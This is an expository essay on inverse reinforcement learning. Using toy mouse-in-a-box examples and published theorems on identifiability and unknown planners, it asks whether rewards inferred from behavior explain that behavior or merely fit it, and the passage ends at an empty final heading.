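# Whether rewards inferred from behavior are scientific explanations or flexible curve fitting

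## How a reward is inferred from behavior, and why critics call it curve fitting

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. A researcher records the choices of an animal, a person or a machine and computes a reward function under which those choices would be the best available or nearly so. Engineers use such rewards to train robots and recommend routes. Scientists often present the reward as the reason for the behavior. Economists have done similar work since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show how the two fields ended up with nearly the same equations despite their separate origins.

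Critics object to treating inferred rewards as scientific explanations. They argue that if a researcher can find some reward to fit any behavior, then finding one is not a discovery, and the exercise is curve fitting described in psychological terms. Judging this objection requires some technical concepts, most of which can be explained using the example of one mouse in a box.

### From a reward to behavior

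Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the problem with an experimental psychologist who wants to understand what drives a mouse. Suppose the psychologist puts the mouse in a box with two chambers, one with food and one empty. At each time step, the mouse leaves its chamber through either a striped tunnel or a plain one. Whichever chamber it starts in, the striped tunnel leads to the food chamber and the plain tunnel leads to the empty one.

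The mouse's *state* is the chamber it is in. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a state as holding all the relevant information about the situation, so if hunger affects the choice, "hungry in the food chamber" and "full in the food chamber" are different states. The *actions* are the two tunnels. The *environment* consists of the available states and actions, and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. In this box those probabilities are all zero or one, but a door that sometimes jammed would put some of them in between. A *policy* is the probability of each action in each state, which describes the behavior but doesn't explain why it occurs. For example, "takes the striped tunnel 71 percent of the time, from either chamber" is a complete policy for this mouse.

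A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and the theory assumes that the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. For example, the mouse might get 1 for every step it begins in the food chamber and 0 for every step it begins in the empty one. Later rewards count for less, and a *discount factor*, β, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At β = 0.9, a unit of reward is worth 0.9 now if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. The *long-run value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. An environment, a reward function and a discount factor together form a *Markov decision process*, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

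Going from the reward to the behavior is the forward problem. Its central tool is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here r is the reward, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing the best actions afterward. For the mouse, the equation's only solution gives the food chamber a value of 10 and the empty chamber a value of 9. The striped tunnel is therefore worth 0.9 more than the plain one from either chamber, so an optimal mouse always takes it.

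Real mice do not. Most models of behavior therefore assume *softly optimal* choice, in which better actions are likelier but not certain. The usual formula is the softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

The sum runs over every action b open to the agent, and σ sets the amount of noise. As σ shrinks toward zero the agent becomes optimal; as it grows the agent approaches a coin flip. Since the agent will go on choosing softly in the future, the value of the future has to follow the same rule, and a smooth stand-in for the maximum replaces the maximum itself. This is the soft Bellman equation:

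V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

With σ = 1, the striped tunnel keeps its advantage of 0.9, which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.71. This reward produces the policy described above.

Those equations are compatible with two explanations of why the mouse's choices vary. In the economists' interpretation, as Rawat and Rust explain it, the agent always picks what is best at that moment, but its preferences shift with small shocks that the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow a particular distribution, their effects average out to the softmax. In the interpretation common in machine learning, the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake. Both explanations predict exactly the same probabilities, so we cannot tell which is right from choice frequencies.

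### From behavior to a reward

In the inverse problem, the psychologist knows the environment and tries to infer the reward from the mouse's behavior. Over 100 steps, the mouse takes the striped tunnel 71 times. The unknown reward of the food chamber is w, the reward of the empty chamber is fixed at 0, and β and σ stay at 0.9 and 1. Each candidate w implies a policy, which gives a probability to every choice the mouse made. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood*, the probability that a mouse with that reward would have produced exactly this record.

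At w = 0 the model mouse chooses a tunnel at random. At w = 3 it takes the striped tunnel 94 percent of the time, far too often to match the record. The likelihood peaks almost exactly at w = 1, where the record is about 9,000 times more probable than at w = 0. For larger problems a computer does the same thing in a loop. It solves the soft Bellman equation for a trial reward, compares the resulting behavior with the data, adjusts the reward and repeats. When the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, the loop stops when the model agent accumulates as much of each feature as the real one did. For the mouse, that means the model visits the food chamber as often as the animal did.

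The estimate of 1 assumes that the mouse knows where the tunnels lead, discounts at 0.9, and chooses by the softmax with σ = 1. The psychologist measured none of these. Every IRL method needs some such assumption about the *planner*, which turns a reward and a set of beliefs into a policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the planner the behavioral model and note that a complete account of how human preferences relate to human behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Without such an account, most algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality.

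### Why anyone wants a reward when a policy would do

The figure of 71 percent is enough to record what the mouse does. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which set up the problem in its modern form, gives two reasons to infer a reward as well. The practical reason is that a machine that recovers an expert's reward can use it to acquire the expert's skill. The scientific reason is that reinforcement learning was already a candidate model of how animals and people learn. Such a model needs a reward, so researchers would want to find out which reward a natural system is optimizing.

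Ng and Russell also held that a reward is often a much more compact description of behavior than a policy. In the mouse's case, one number replaces only two probabilities, but the same number would also work in a maze of a thousand rooms with food in one of them. In practice, how compact a reward is depends on who builds it. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a Google Maps route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function was an engineering success, improving the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, but it is not a short summary of what drivers want.

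The stronger attraction of inferring a reward is that it can be used in new environments. As Arora and Doshi point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change in the environment, such as in how reliably actions work, probably makes a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. Economists have long used the same idea to forecast the effects of measures that no government has tried. Denmark has one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for anyone to estimate the effect of a cut from past data. In a 2022 study described by Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues inferred consumers' preferences from car ownership and trading under the existing tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other taxes. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on gas leaves most Danes better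 off, brings in more revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. These forecasts depend on the inferred preferences staying the same after the reform. If the preferences only restate how Danes behave under the present tax, they give no basis for predicting behavior under a different one.

### The charge, taken apart

Researchers who study human movement usually work with a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed. In *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) describe a common argument in which proponents of a cost show that it compares well with the data, then conclude that it is the underlying cause of the movement and not simply a fit. Critics deny that a good fit justifies this conclusion. Psychologists have had a similar dispute over Bayesian models of cognition. But the accusation of curve fitting combines three claims,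 and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

One claim is that some reward fits any behavior. This is true for strictly optimal agents because, as Amin and Singh note, any behavior is optimal if the agent gets the same reward whatever it does. A constant reward no longer fits every behavior if the agent is softly optimal. A mouse with a constant reward would choose each tunnel with equal probability, so 71 trips out of 100 through the striped tunnel would be unlikely. Rawat and Rust instead set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. The mouse then gets −0.34 for the striped tunnel and −1.24 for the plain one. With these rewards and σ = 1, the soft Bellman equation gives every state a value of zero, whatever the discount factor, and the softmax returns 71 percent and 29 percent. This method works for any softly optimal policy because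 the rewards are just the policy's probabilities expressed as logarithms.

However, some reward is guaranteed to fit any behavior only if the researcher lets the reward depend freely on both state and action. If the psychologist requires the reward to depend on the chamber alone, every possible reward implies that the mouse takes the striped tunnel equally often from each chamber, because the two tunnels lead to the same places from both. A mouse that took the striped tunnel 90 percent of the time from the empty chamber and 50 percent from the food chamber would rule out all of these rewards, as long as the other assumptions held. Whether some reward always fits therefore depends on which rewards the researcher allows, and mathematical proof can settle the question for each class of rewards.

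A different claim is that the fitted reward is not unique. Ng and Russell recognized from the beginning that a large set of rewards would make the same policy optimal, and they called this a key issue for every version of the problem they studied. The mouse's choices, for example, depend only on the product of β and w, divided by σ, so a mouse that values food at 1 and discounts at 0.9 behaves exactly like one with the same noise that values food at 1.8 and discounts at 0.5. Some of this freedom is harmless, since doubling the reward and the noise together changes only the units. But a patient mouse with a mild liking for food and an impatient mouse with a strong one would behave differently in a box where food took longer to reach. Proofs are again the right evidence for this claim, together with a statement of what data the researcher has.

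The most damaging claim is that the fitted reward predicts nothing beyond the data it was fitted to. A proof about a single box cannot establish this. Suppose the psychologist swaps the tunnels overnight, so that the plain one now leads to the food, and the mouse learns of the change. If the reward is 1 for being in the food chamber, the mouse should now take the plain tunnel 71 percent of the time. If the reward is the logarithm of its old choice probabilities, it should keep taking the striped tunnel 71 percent of the time. Both rewards fit the original data equally well, but they make opposite predictions here, and watching the mouse would show which is wrong.

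Critics point out that some reward always fits, but it does not follow that the inferred reward predicts nothing. A curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points, yet physicists still learn from fitting straight lines to data. However, a good fit to the original 100 choices gives defenders no reason to prefer the food reward over its rival.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

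Much of the disagreement comes from confusing description, prediction and explanation. The policy describes the mouse's behavior. It also predicts it, since an observer who knows only the figure of 71 percent can predict the next 100 choices in the same box well without assuming that the mouse wants anything. Explaining the choices by a reward means claiming that they depend on it, so that the mouse takes the striped tunnel because the food is there and would have gone elsewhere if the food had been elsewhere. In movement research, Berniker and colleagues argue that if a cost really causes people's movements, a researcher who infers it in one setting should be able to predict movement in another.

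Biologists also distinguish between explaining how a behavior comes about, through physiology, and explaining why it occurs, through its usefulness to the organism. According to *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (2018), models of optimal action mainly explain why, although the variables in the cost function may be clues to what the nervous system has to track. A reward can therefore be a serious explanation of the mouse's behavior without implying that its brain solves a Bellman equation.

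How closely inferred preferences must match an agent's real ones depends on how the researcher will use them. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who uses IRL to imitate an agent doesn't need them to match, as long as they help with the imitation. But the match is essential for someone who wants to understand the agent's motives.

Even a well-designed test leaves room for argument, because a hypothesis predicts nothing observable without auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of those assumptions could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this point to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who made it early in the twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who later extended it to all knowledge. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory,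 proposed an eighth planet and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's unexpected orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. The psychologist faces the same problem if the mouse keeps using the striped tunnel after the swap. The mouse may never have wanted the food, or it may not have noticed yet that the tunnels changed. More days in the box would help to tell these apart, provided the psychologist decides beforehand how many days are enough.

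## Proofs that one behavior fits many rewards

Two of the critics' claims are mathematical, namely that any behavior fits some reward and that the fitted reward is not unique. The proofs about these claims assume ideal conditions, in which the psychologist has ample data, knows how the animal turns rewards into choices, and knows that the animal understands where each action leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, treat the policy as known exactly, because an observer who watches a softly optimal agent long enough can learn it from how often the agent takes each action in each state. Any remaining doubt about the reward comes from the problem itself, and more data from the same box will not remove it.

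A second animal is in a box with two chambers, A and B. It can stay where it is or move to the other chamber, and both actions always succeed. It discounts at β = 0.9 and chooses by the softmax with σ = 1. It moves 80 percent of the time when it is in A and stays 90 percent of the time when it is in B. In the long run it spends about 89 percent of its time in B, so a natural guess is that it likes being there.

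### Rewards that make any behavior optimal

The simplest case is a constant reward, which fits any behavior if we assume the animal is strictly optimal. In this box, a reward of 1 at every step gives every policy the same value, 10, so every policy is optimal.

Cao and colleagues mention another degenerate kind of reward, given only for the action the animal actually takes. It is harder to dismiss as a technicality because it doesn't also make the opposite behavior optimal. Suppose a strictly optimal animal always does the same thing in each state, and the psychologist's reward is 1 for doing that thing and 0 for anything else. The observed policy gets the maximum reward at every step, and any departure from it gets less. The observed policy is therefore the only optimal one, even though the reward just lists what the animal does.

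Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the constant reward has left a "wrongful impression" that rewards can never be identified. A constant reward can't explain the behavior of a softly optimal animal that favors one action over another. But Kim and colleagues also describe an environment in which softly optimal behavior reveals almost nothing about the reward. Every action sends the agent to a room picked at random, and one room gives 10 more reward than the others. Since the agent can't affect where it goes, it chooses its actions at random, just as it would if all the rooms gave the same reward. An observer therefore can't learn from its behavior which room is more valuable, however long they watch.

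In most environments, though, an agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that doesn't. A strictly optimal agent shows only which action is best, while a softly optimal agent also shows how much worse the other actions are, because it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Skalse and Abate prove that softly optimal behavior determines how the agent's reward ranks every policy in the environment where the researcher observed it. Strictly optimal behavior doesn't guarantee this, because in all but the smallest environments two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

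### Bonuses that cancel out

Even a softly optimal agent's behavior doesn't fully determine its reward, and computer scientists described the remaining freedom while working on a different problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Engineers often add intermediate bonuses to help a program learn, but badly chosen ones can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on that paper, gives the example of a program that learned to ride a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it circled the starting point and collected the bonus on part of every lap.

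The remedy is to take back the bonus when the program gives up its progress. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, like a height on a map. For every step from state s to state s′, add this to the reward:

βh(s′) − h(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher h and loses reward when it moves to one with lower h. Over a long path, the agent loses what it gained for reaching each state when it leaves that state at the next step, and discounting makes the two amounts match exactly. The total is therefore −h of the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect that amount, so it can't favor one policy over another.

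Klassen sets out the formal proof in a few lines. It begins with the Bellman equation for the original reward:

Q(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [r(s,a) + β max Q(s′,b)]

The maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. Subtract h(s) from both sides. Then add βh(s′) inside the brackets and compensate by subtracting h(s′) inside the maximum:

Q(s,a) − h(s) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [r(s,a) + βh(s′) − h(s) + β max (Q(s′,b) − h(s′))]

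This is the Bellman equation for the reward with the bonus added, and its solution is Q(s,a) − h(s). The bonus changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The algebra also works if the smooth maximum from the soft Bellman equation replaces the ordinary one. The softmax depends only on differences between action values, so a softly optimal agent chooses each action with the same probability as before.

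This technique, called potential-based shaping, works with any h, so the theorem shows that each policy fits infinitely many rewards. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, multiplying the reward by a positive number is the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

### Counting what the behavior leaves open

A reward that can depend on both state and action has one more free number per state than a policy does, as Cao and colleagues note. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward contains |S| × |A| free numbers. The policy contains |S|(|A| − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one. For the animal in the box, two probabilities have to determine four rewards. In a maze with 1,000 rooms and four actions in each, 3,000 probabilities would have to determine 4,000 rewards.

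Cao and colleagues prove that the missing numbers are the long-run values of the states. Under the softmax, σ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The psychologist knows everything on the right-hand side except V, and the behavior provides no information about V. According to the theorem, for any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy. Any two such rewards differ only by a shaping bonus. So in a known environment, a softly optimal agent's behavior determines its reward for states and actions, except for a shaping bonus.

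Here are three of the infinitely many rewards that fit the animal in the box perfectly:

| Reward | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving earns nothing | −0.40 | 0 | 1.21 | 0 | 12.08 | 13.18 |
| Staying earns nothing | 0 | 14.92 | 0 | −15.73 | 16.09 | 1.05 |

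The last two describe very different animals. If moving earns nothing, the animal enjoys resting in B, mildly dislikes resting in A and doesn't care about moving between them. If staying earns nothing, it is indifferent to resting in either chamber, loves going from A to B and hates going back. The first animal is slightly better off in B, while the second is much better off in A because its favorite trip starts there. Yet both move from A 80 percent of the time and stay in B 90 percent of the time, so even unlimited observation of this box would not tell them apart.

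Economists commonly get a unique answer by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. The last two rows of the table come from two such assumptions. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is far from harmless. If it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the behavior perfectly.

### The policy under another name

The first row of the table is the logarithmic reward that also fitted the mouse, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. The proof that it always works is short. Take any policy with no zero probabilities, since zero has no logarithm, and set the reward to r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s). Then guess that every state has a value of zero. If the guess is right, the future adds nothing to the value of an action, so Q(s,a) is also σ log π(a|s). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation confirms the guess:

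V(s) = σ log Σ exp(log π(a|s)) = σ log Σ π(a|s) = σ log 1 = 0

The equation has only one solution, so these are the values. The softmax then returns the original policy.

The discount factor and the transition probabilities appear in the soft Bellman equation only as multipliers of V. Because V is zero everywhere, they drop out, and the proof holds for any values they take. That is why this reward predicted no change when the psychologist swapped the mouse's tunnels. It also predicts no change after any other alteration to where the actions lead or how reliably they work, as long as the states, the actions and σ stay the same. An animal with this reward has no reason to look ahead. The reward favors each action to the extent that the animal already takes it, so planning, which was supposed to help explain the behavior, explains none of it.

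This result is the strongest support for the charge of curve fitting. When the reward is unrestricted, the logarithm of the policy itself is one of the rewards that fit perfectly. However the box is rearranged, using this reward gives the same prediction as copying the old percentages and ignoring rewards. So a perfect fit with an unrestricted reward is no evidence that the animal is pursuing anything.

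Some working algorithms get their fit in much the same way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) examines IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2021. IQ-Learn adjusts the action values, Q, until their softmax matches the expert's choices, then solves the soft Bellman equation for the reward. Most other methods try out rewards and work out the behavior each one implies. IQ-Learn's last step always succeeds because any Q defines some reward that satisfies the equation. Algebra therefore guarantees that the reward is consistent with the behavior, but the method doesn't single out one reward without a further assumption, such as a known reward for one action.

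The rewards that fit the same softly optimal policy have a good deal in common. So, at least for softly optimal agents, Kim and colleagues go too far when they write that "no meaningful understanding of the decision maker can be obtained by IRL" if researchers can't identify a model's rewards.

### What all the fitting rewards agree on

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, put the trivial reward to good use. They show that a researcher can use the logarithm of the policy as a stand-in for the agent's unknown reward when comparing one policy with another. As long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits the behavior gives the same difference in value between any two policies. The reason is that a shaping bonus adds the same total to every policy,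 so it disappears when the researcher subtracts one policy's value from another's.

The three rewards in the table illustrate this for an animal that starts in A and compares two plans, staying in A forever or moving to B and staying there. The plans are worth −16.09 and −1.17 under the logarithm of the policy, −4.01 and 10.91 if moving earns nothing, and 0 and 14.92 if staying earns nothing. The difference is always 14.92, so the psychologist can conclude that going to B is a much better plan for this animal without knowing whether the chamber or the trip attracts it.

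All the rewards that fit the behavior also give the same prediction of what the agent would do if it lost some of its options. Van der Laan and colleagues have in mind applications such as removing an option from an online platform and restricting the treatments available to a doctor. In the box, the psychologist could lock the exit from B, so that an animal that goes in can't come out. Under all three rewards, an animal that knows about the lock will move from A 78 percent of the time, down from 80. Someone who copied the old percentages would expect no change in A.

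In the economists' interpretation of the softmax, an animal that can leave B does so when a passing shock makes leaving attractive. Without that option, B is slightly less worth entering, which explains the small drop. This prediction could turn out to be false. But every reward that fits the behavior yields the same prediction, so a failure would count against the assumed planner, discount factor or beliefs and couldn't help the psychologist choose between the rewards.

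### Where the agreement ends

The agreement depends on the discount factor. Suppose the animal in the box stopped caring about the future, so that β fell from 0.9 to 0. If its reward is the logarithm of the policy, it would still move from A 80 percent of the time. If moving earns nothing, it would move 60 percent of the time, because only its mild dislike of resting in A would count. If staying earns nothing, it would almost always move. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that whenever actions affect where the agent goes, a reward inferred under one discount factor is not guaranteed to predict behavior under another.

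If a researcher assigns a reward of 1 to pressing a lever, the reward could belong to the press itself or to what the press brings about. Both interpretations predict the same behavior as long as the lever always has the same effect. They can predict different behavior if the transition probabilities change, so that pressing the lever leads to something else.

Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the action, which makes this second kind of freedom visible. Suppose a lever sends an animal to the left room or the right room with equal probability. Adding a reward of 1,000 for arriving on the left and a penalty of 1,000 for arriving on the right doesn't change the animal's behavior, because the two average to zero. But if the lever begins to lead left 51 percent of the time, each press is worth an extra 20 on average, which could outweigh everything else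 the animal wants. If the reward and penalty were swapped, each press would be worth 20 less, giving the animal a reason to avoid the lever. Both versions fit the original behavior equally well.

Because such adjustments to the reward can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change in the environment can make rewards that fit the same behavior rank policies very differently. Skalse and Abate measure this difference on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, the greatest possible distance. They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, some rewards compatible with the old behavior are at distance 1 from each other.

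This worst-case theorem concerns what a researcher can guarantee when every conceivable reward is a candidate, including rewards with huge values that cancel exactly in the original environment. Few psychologists would take such a reward seriously as an account of what an animal wants. But to exclude it, researchers have to judge which rewards are plausible, and they can't derive that judgment from the observed behavior.

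Rawat and Rust's survey, published in August 2026, reports that economists and computer scientists agree that, without further restrictions, behavior in one environment identifies only a family of rewards. Some forecasts are the same for the whole family, while others depend on which member the researcher picks. This dependence is a serious limitation for a researcher with a single data set. But it also means that most of these rewards are more than restatements of the policy, because they make different predictions about a rearranged box. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its reward up to a constant.

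### Proofs about unrestricted rewards

As the mouse's case showed, a perfect fit is not always guaranteed if the reward may depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues work out exactly when such a reward can fit a softly optimal agent. The policy must satisfy one equation for each combination of state and action, and the only unknowns are the values of the states. There are generally more equations than unknowns, so many policies have no such reward.

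The animal in the box is one of them. Like the mouse, it can reach the same places from either chamber, so a reward that depended only on the chamber would make its odds of choosing B the same from both. But its odds are 4 to 1 from A and 9 to 1 from B. Given the assumed planner, no reward values for the two chambers can produce these odds, so the natural guess that the animal just likes being in B is false.

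A reward of 1.70 for each step the animal begins in B fits the behavior exactly once a penalty of 0.41 for each move is added. But this uses two adjustable numbers to fit two probabilities, and some pair of numbers would have fitted any other two probabilities just as well, provided no probability was zero. The exact fit therefore does little to support the plausible account that the animal likes B and finds moving tiring. If the same two numbers had to account for 3,000 probabilities in the 1,000-room maze, they would fit almost no policy.

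## Proofs about agents whose planning and beliefs are unknown

The proofs so far assume that the psychologist knows the animal's planner (how the animal turns rewards into choices) and its beliefs about the box. Nobody knows this much about a real mouse, let alone a person. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that when both the reward and the planner are unknown, behavior alone cannot rule out any reward.

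### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In this setup, the planner can be any rule, however irrational. A planner and a reward together explain an agent's behavior if the planner, given that reward, returns the policy the agent follows. The usual explanation of the mouse that takes the striped tunnel 71 percent of the time is a softmax planner with a reward of 1 for being in the food chamber. We could also reverse the sign of both parts. The mouse then dislikes the food chamber, where its reward is −1, but still takes the striped tunnel 71 percent of the time because its planner favors bad actions exactly as much as the softmax planner favors good ones. Or the planner might ignore the reward and send the mouse through the striped tunnel 71 percent of the time out of habit, in which case any reward is compatible with its behavior.

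The proof needs only a habit planner, which returns the same policy whatever reward it receives. Every policy has such a planner, so every reward is part of some explanation of the behavior. Natural selection would not remove the food-hating mouse, because it eats as well as any other mouse, so the example can't be dismissed as biologically impossible.

Steinhardt and Evans give a more ordinary example, in which someone has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. If this person is softly optimal, they probably don't care much about the task, since a rational person who cared would do it on the first day. But they may care a lot and discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the present, so that starting tomorrow always looks better than starting today. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to these choices, one that assumed soft optimality and one that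 allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of delay, the first model gave a very high probability that finishing the task was worth less to the person than the effort of doing it. The second never gave this a high probability.

### Why more environments cannot settle the choice

When the planner is unknown, watching an agent in a second, sufficiently different environment no longer identifies its reward. If the psychologist swaps the tunnels, a mouse that hates food and acts against its own interests should switch to the plain one, just like a mouse that likes food. The two mice will behave alike in every other box because the reversed preference and the reversed planning always cancel.

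The psychologist can make the habit fit both sets of data by treating the arrangement of the tunnels as part of the state. The habit then becomes "mostly striped before the swap, mostly plain after it." Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, so no further observation could come as a surprise. A working psychologist doesn't know the complete policy. If they wrote down a fixed habit of using the striped tunnel before the swap, a mouse that switched tunnels would refute it, unless they were allowed to extend the habit afterward.

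Reversing both signs doesn't change the predicted behavior, but it matters to someone who wants to help the mouse and has to decide whether to bring food or take it away. Armstrong and Mindermann show how badly such a helper could do. For any plan, the amount by which it falls short of the best plan under a reward R and the amount by which it falls short of the best plan under −R always add up to the full gap between the best and worst plans for R. So under one of the two rewards, the helper loses at least half of that gap, and the helper can't tell from the mouse's behavior which reward is the real one.

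### Whether simplicity helps

When too many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the version of the work that Mindermann and Armstrong presented at a conference later in 2018, argues that this won't help here. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

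Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so a program for the planner and reward needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Conversely, a few more instructions turn a program for the policy into a degenerate explanation. One such explanation combines a reward of zero with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is. Another rewards the agent for doing whatever the policy does, and its planner always takes the largest immediate reward. A third negates that reward and has the planner take the smallest immediate reward instead. All three are nearly as short as any explanation can be. A few instructions can also negate the reward in a sensible explanation and adjust the planner to produce the same policy, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a sensible reward from its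 opposite.

To show that simplicity would actively mislead us, Mindermann and Armstrong also need the sensible explanation to be longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and give informal arguments. One is that a sensible explanation has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, while one that treats the behavior as just habit would not. Mindermann and Armstrong add that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures, and that some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument. Any particular division into wants and mistakes therefore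 seems to contain information that isn't in the behavior.

### How much depends on the measure of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol "0" and every alternative is enormously long. They therefore limit their theorem to "reasonable" languages, defined as those where a short program can convert any explanation into the degenerate ones. The theorem follows almost immediately from this definition. But the definition fairly describes ordinary programming languages, where a short loop can find the action with the largest reward.

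The paper also considers other measures of complexity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the habit, because following a habit takes no longer than following the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favors the habit, because its reward is zero. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone favors the planner that grabs immediate rewards. If the planner and reward must be about equally complex, all three degenerate explanations fail, but a researcher could still use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

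The step from "about as simple" to "about as probable" is a weaker point in the argument. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer (less than three characters of ordinary text) is about a million times less probable a priori. A few extra instructions could therefore be decisive, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they would favor the sensible explanation.

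In some cases they would count in its favor. Suppose an animal in the 1,000-room maze wants to reach food in one of the rooms and is softly optimal. Its policy consists of 3,000 probabilities, but the shortest program for producing them may well be a map of the maze, the location of the food and the softmax. A program that presents the same policy as a habit would have to contain all of this, plus instructions for labeling it a habit. The degenerate explanation would then be the sensible one with something added. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that degenerate explanations are close to the minimum length. People's wants and biases are complicated, but that doesn't show that a shorter program could produce their behavior without them.

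The same argument would also threaten physics. We could replace the laws of nature with one law, that whatever is on a certain list happens, and put the history of the universe on the list. A program for this would be only slightly longer than the shortest program for the history itself. But if that shortest program works by applying simple laws to a starting state, the list is the longer explanation, and simplicity favors the laws.

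The comparison is less reassuring about people than about the animal in the maze. Mindermann and Armstrong can reply that a sensible explanation has to yield people's biases as well as their behavior, and nobody has found a short way to calculate one from the other. The shortest program for a person's behavior may also not divide neatly into wants and planning. Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture could therefore be true of humans, but they have not proved it.

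### What the theorem means for a fitted reward

Armstrong and Mindermann apply their result to a study in which Evans and colleagues inferred the preferences of simulated agents choosing among vegetarian cafés, donut shops and noodle shops. Evans and colleagues considered six planners. Some agents, for example, would let a nearby donut shop divert them from their plans, and some didn't know which restaurants were open. The method recovered preferences fairly well, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to the list of planners being short and containing no anti-rational ones. Even so, some conclusions took the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or it fails to foresee its own temptations."

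Behavior can therefore rule out combinations of a planner and a reward, even though it can't rule out a reward by itself. For example, a mouse's behavior can't contradict a psychologist who claims only that the mouse likes food, but it could contradict one who also claims that the mouse is softly optimal.

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that they didn't learn from observing behavior. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

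Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions could also help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. We could then tell which reward she has if we also knew what the algorithm's variables stood for, which is hard to establish in a brain.

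### Trading beliefs against losses

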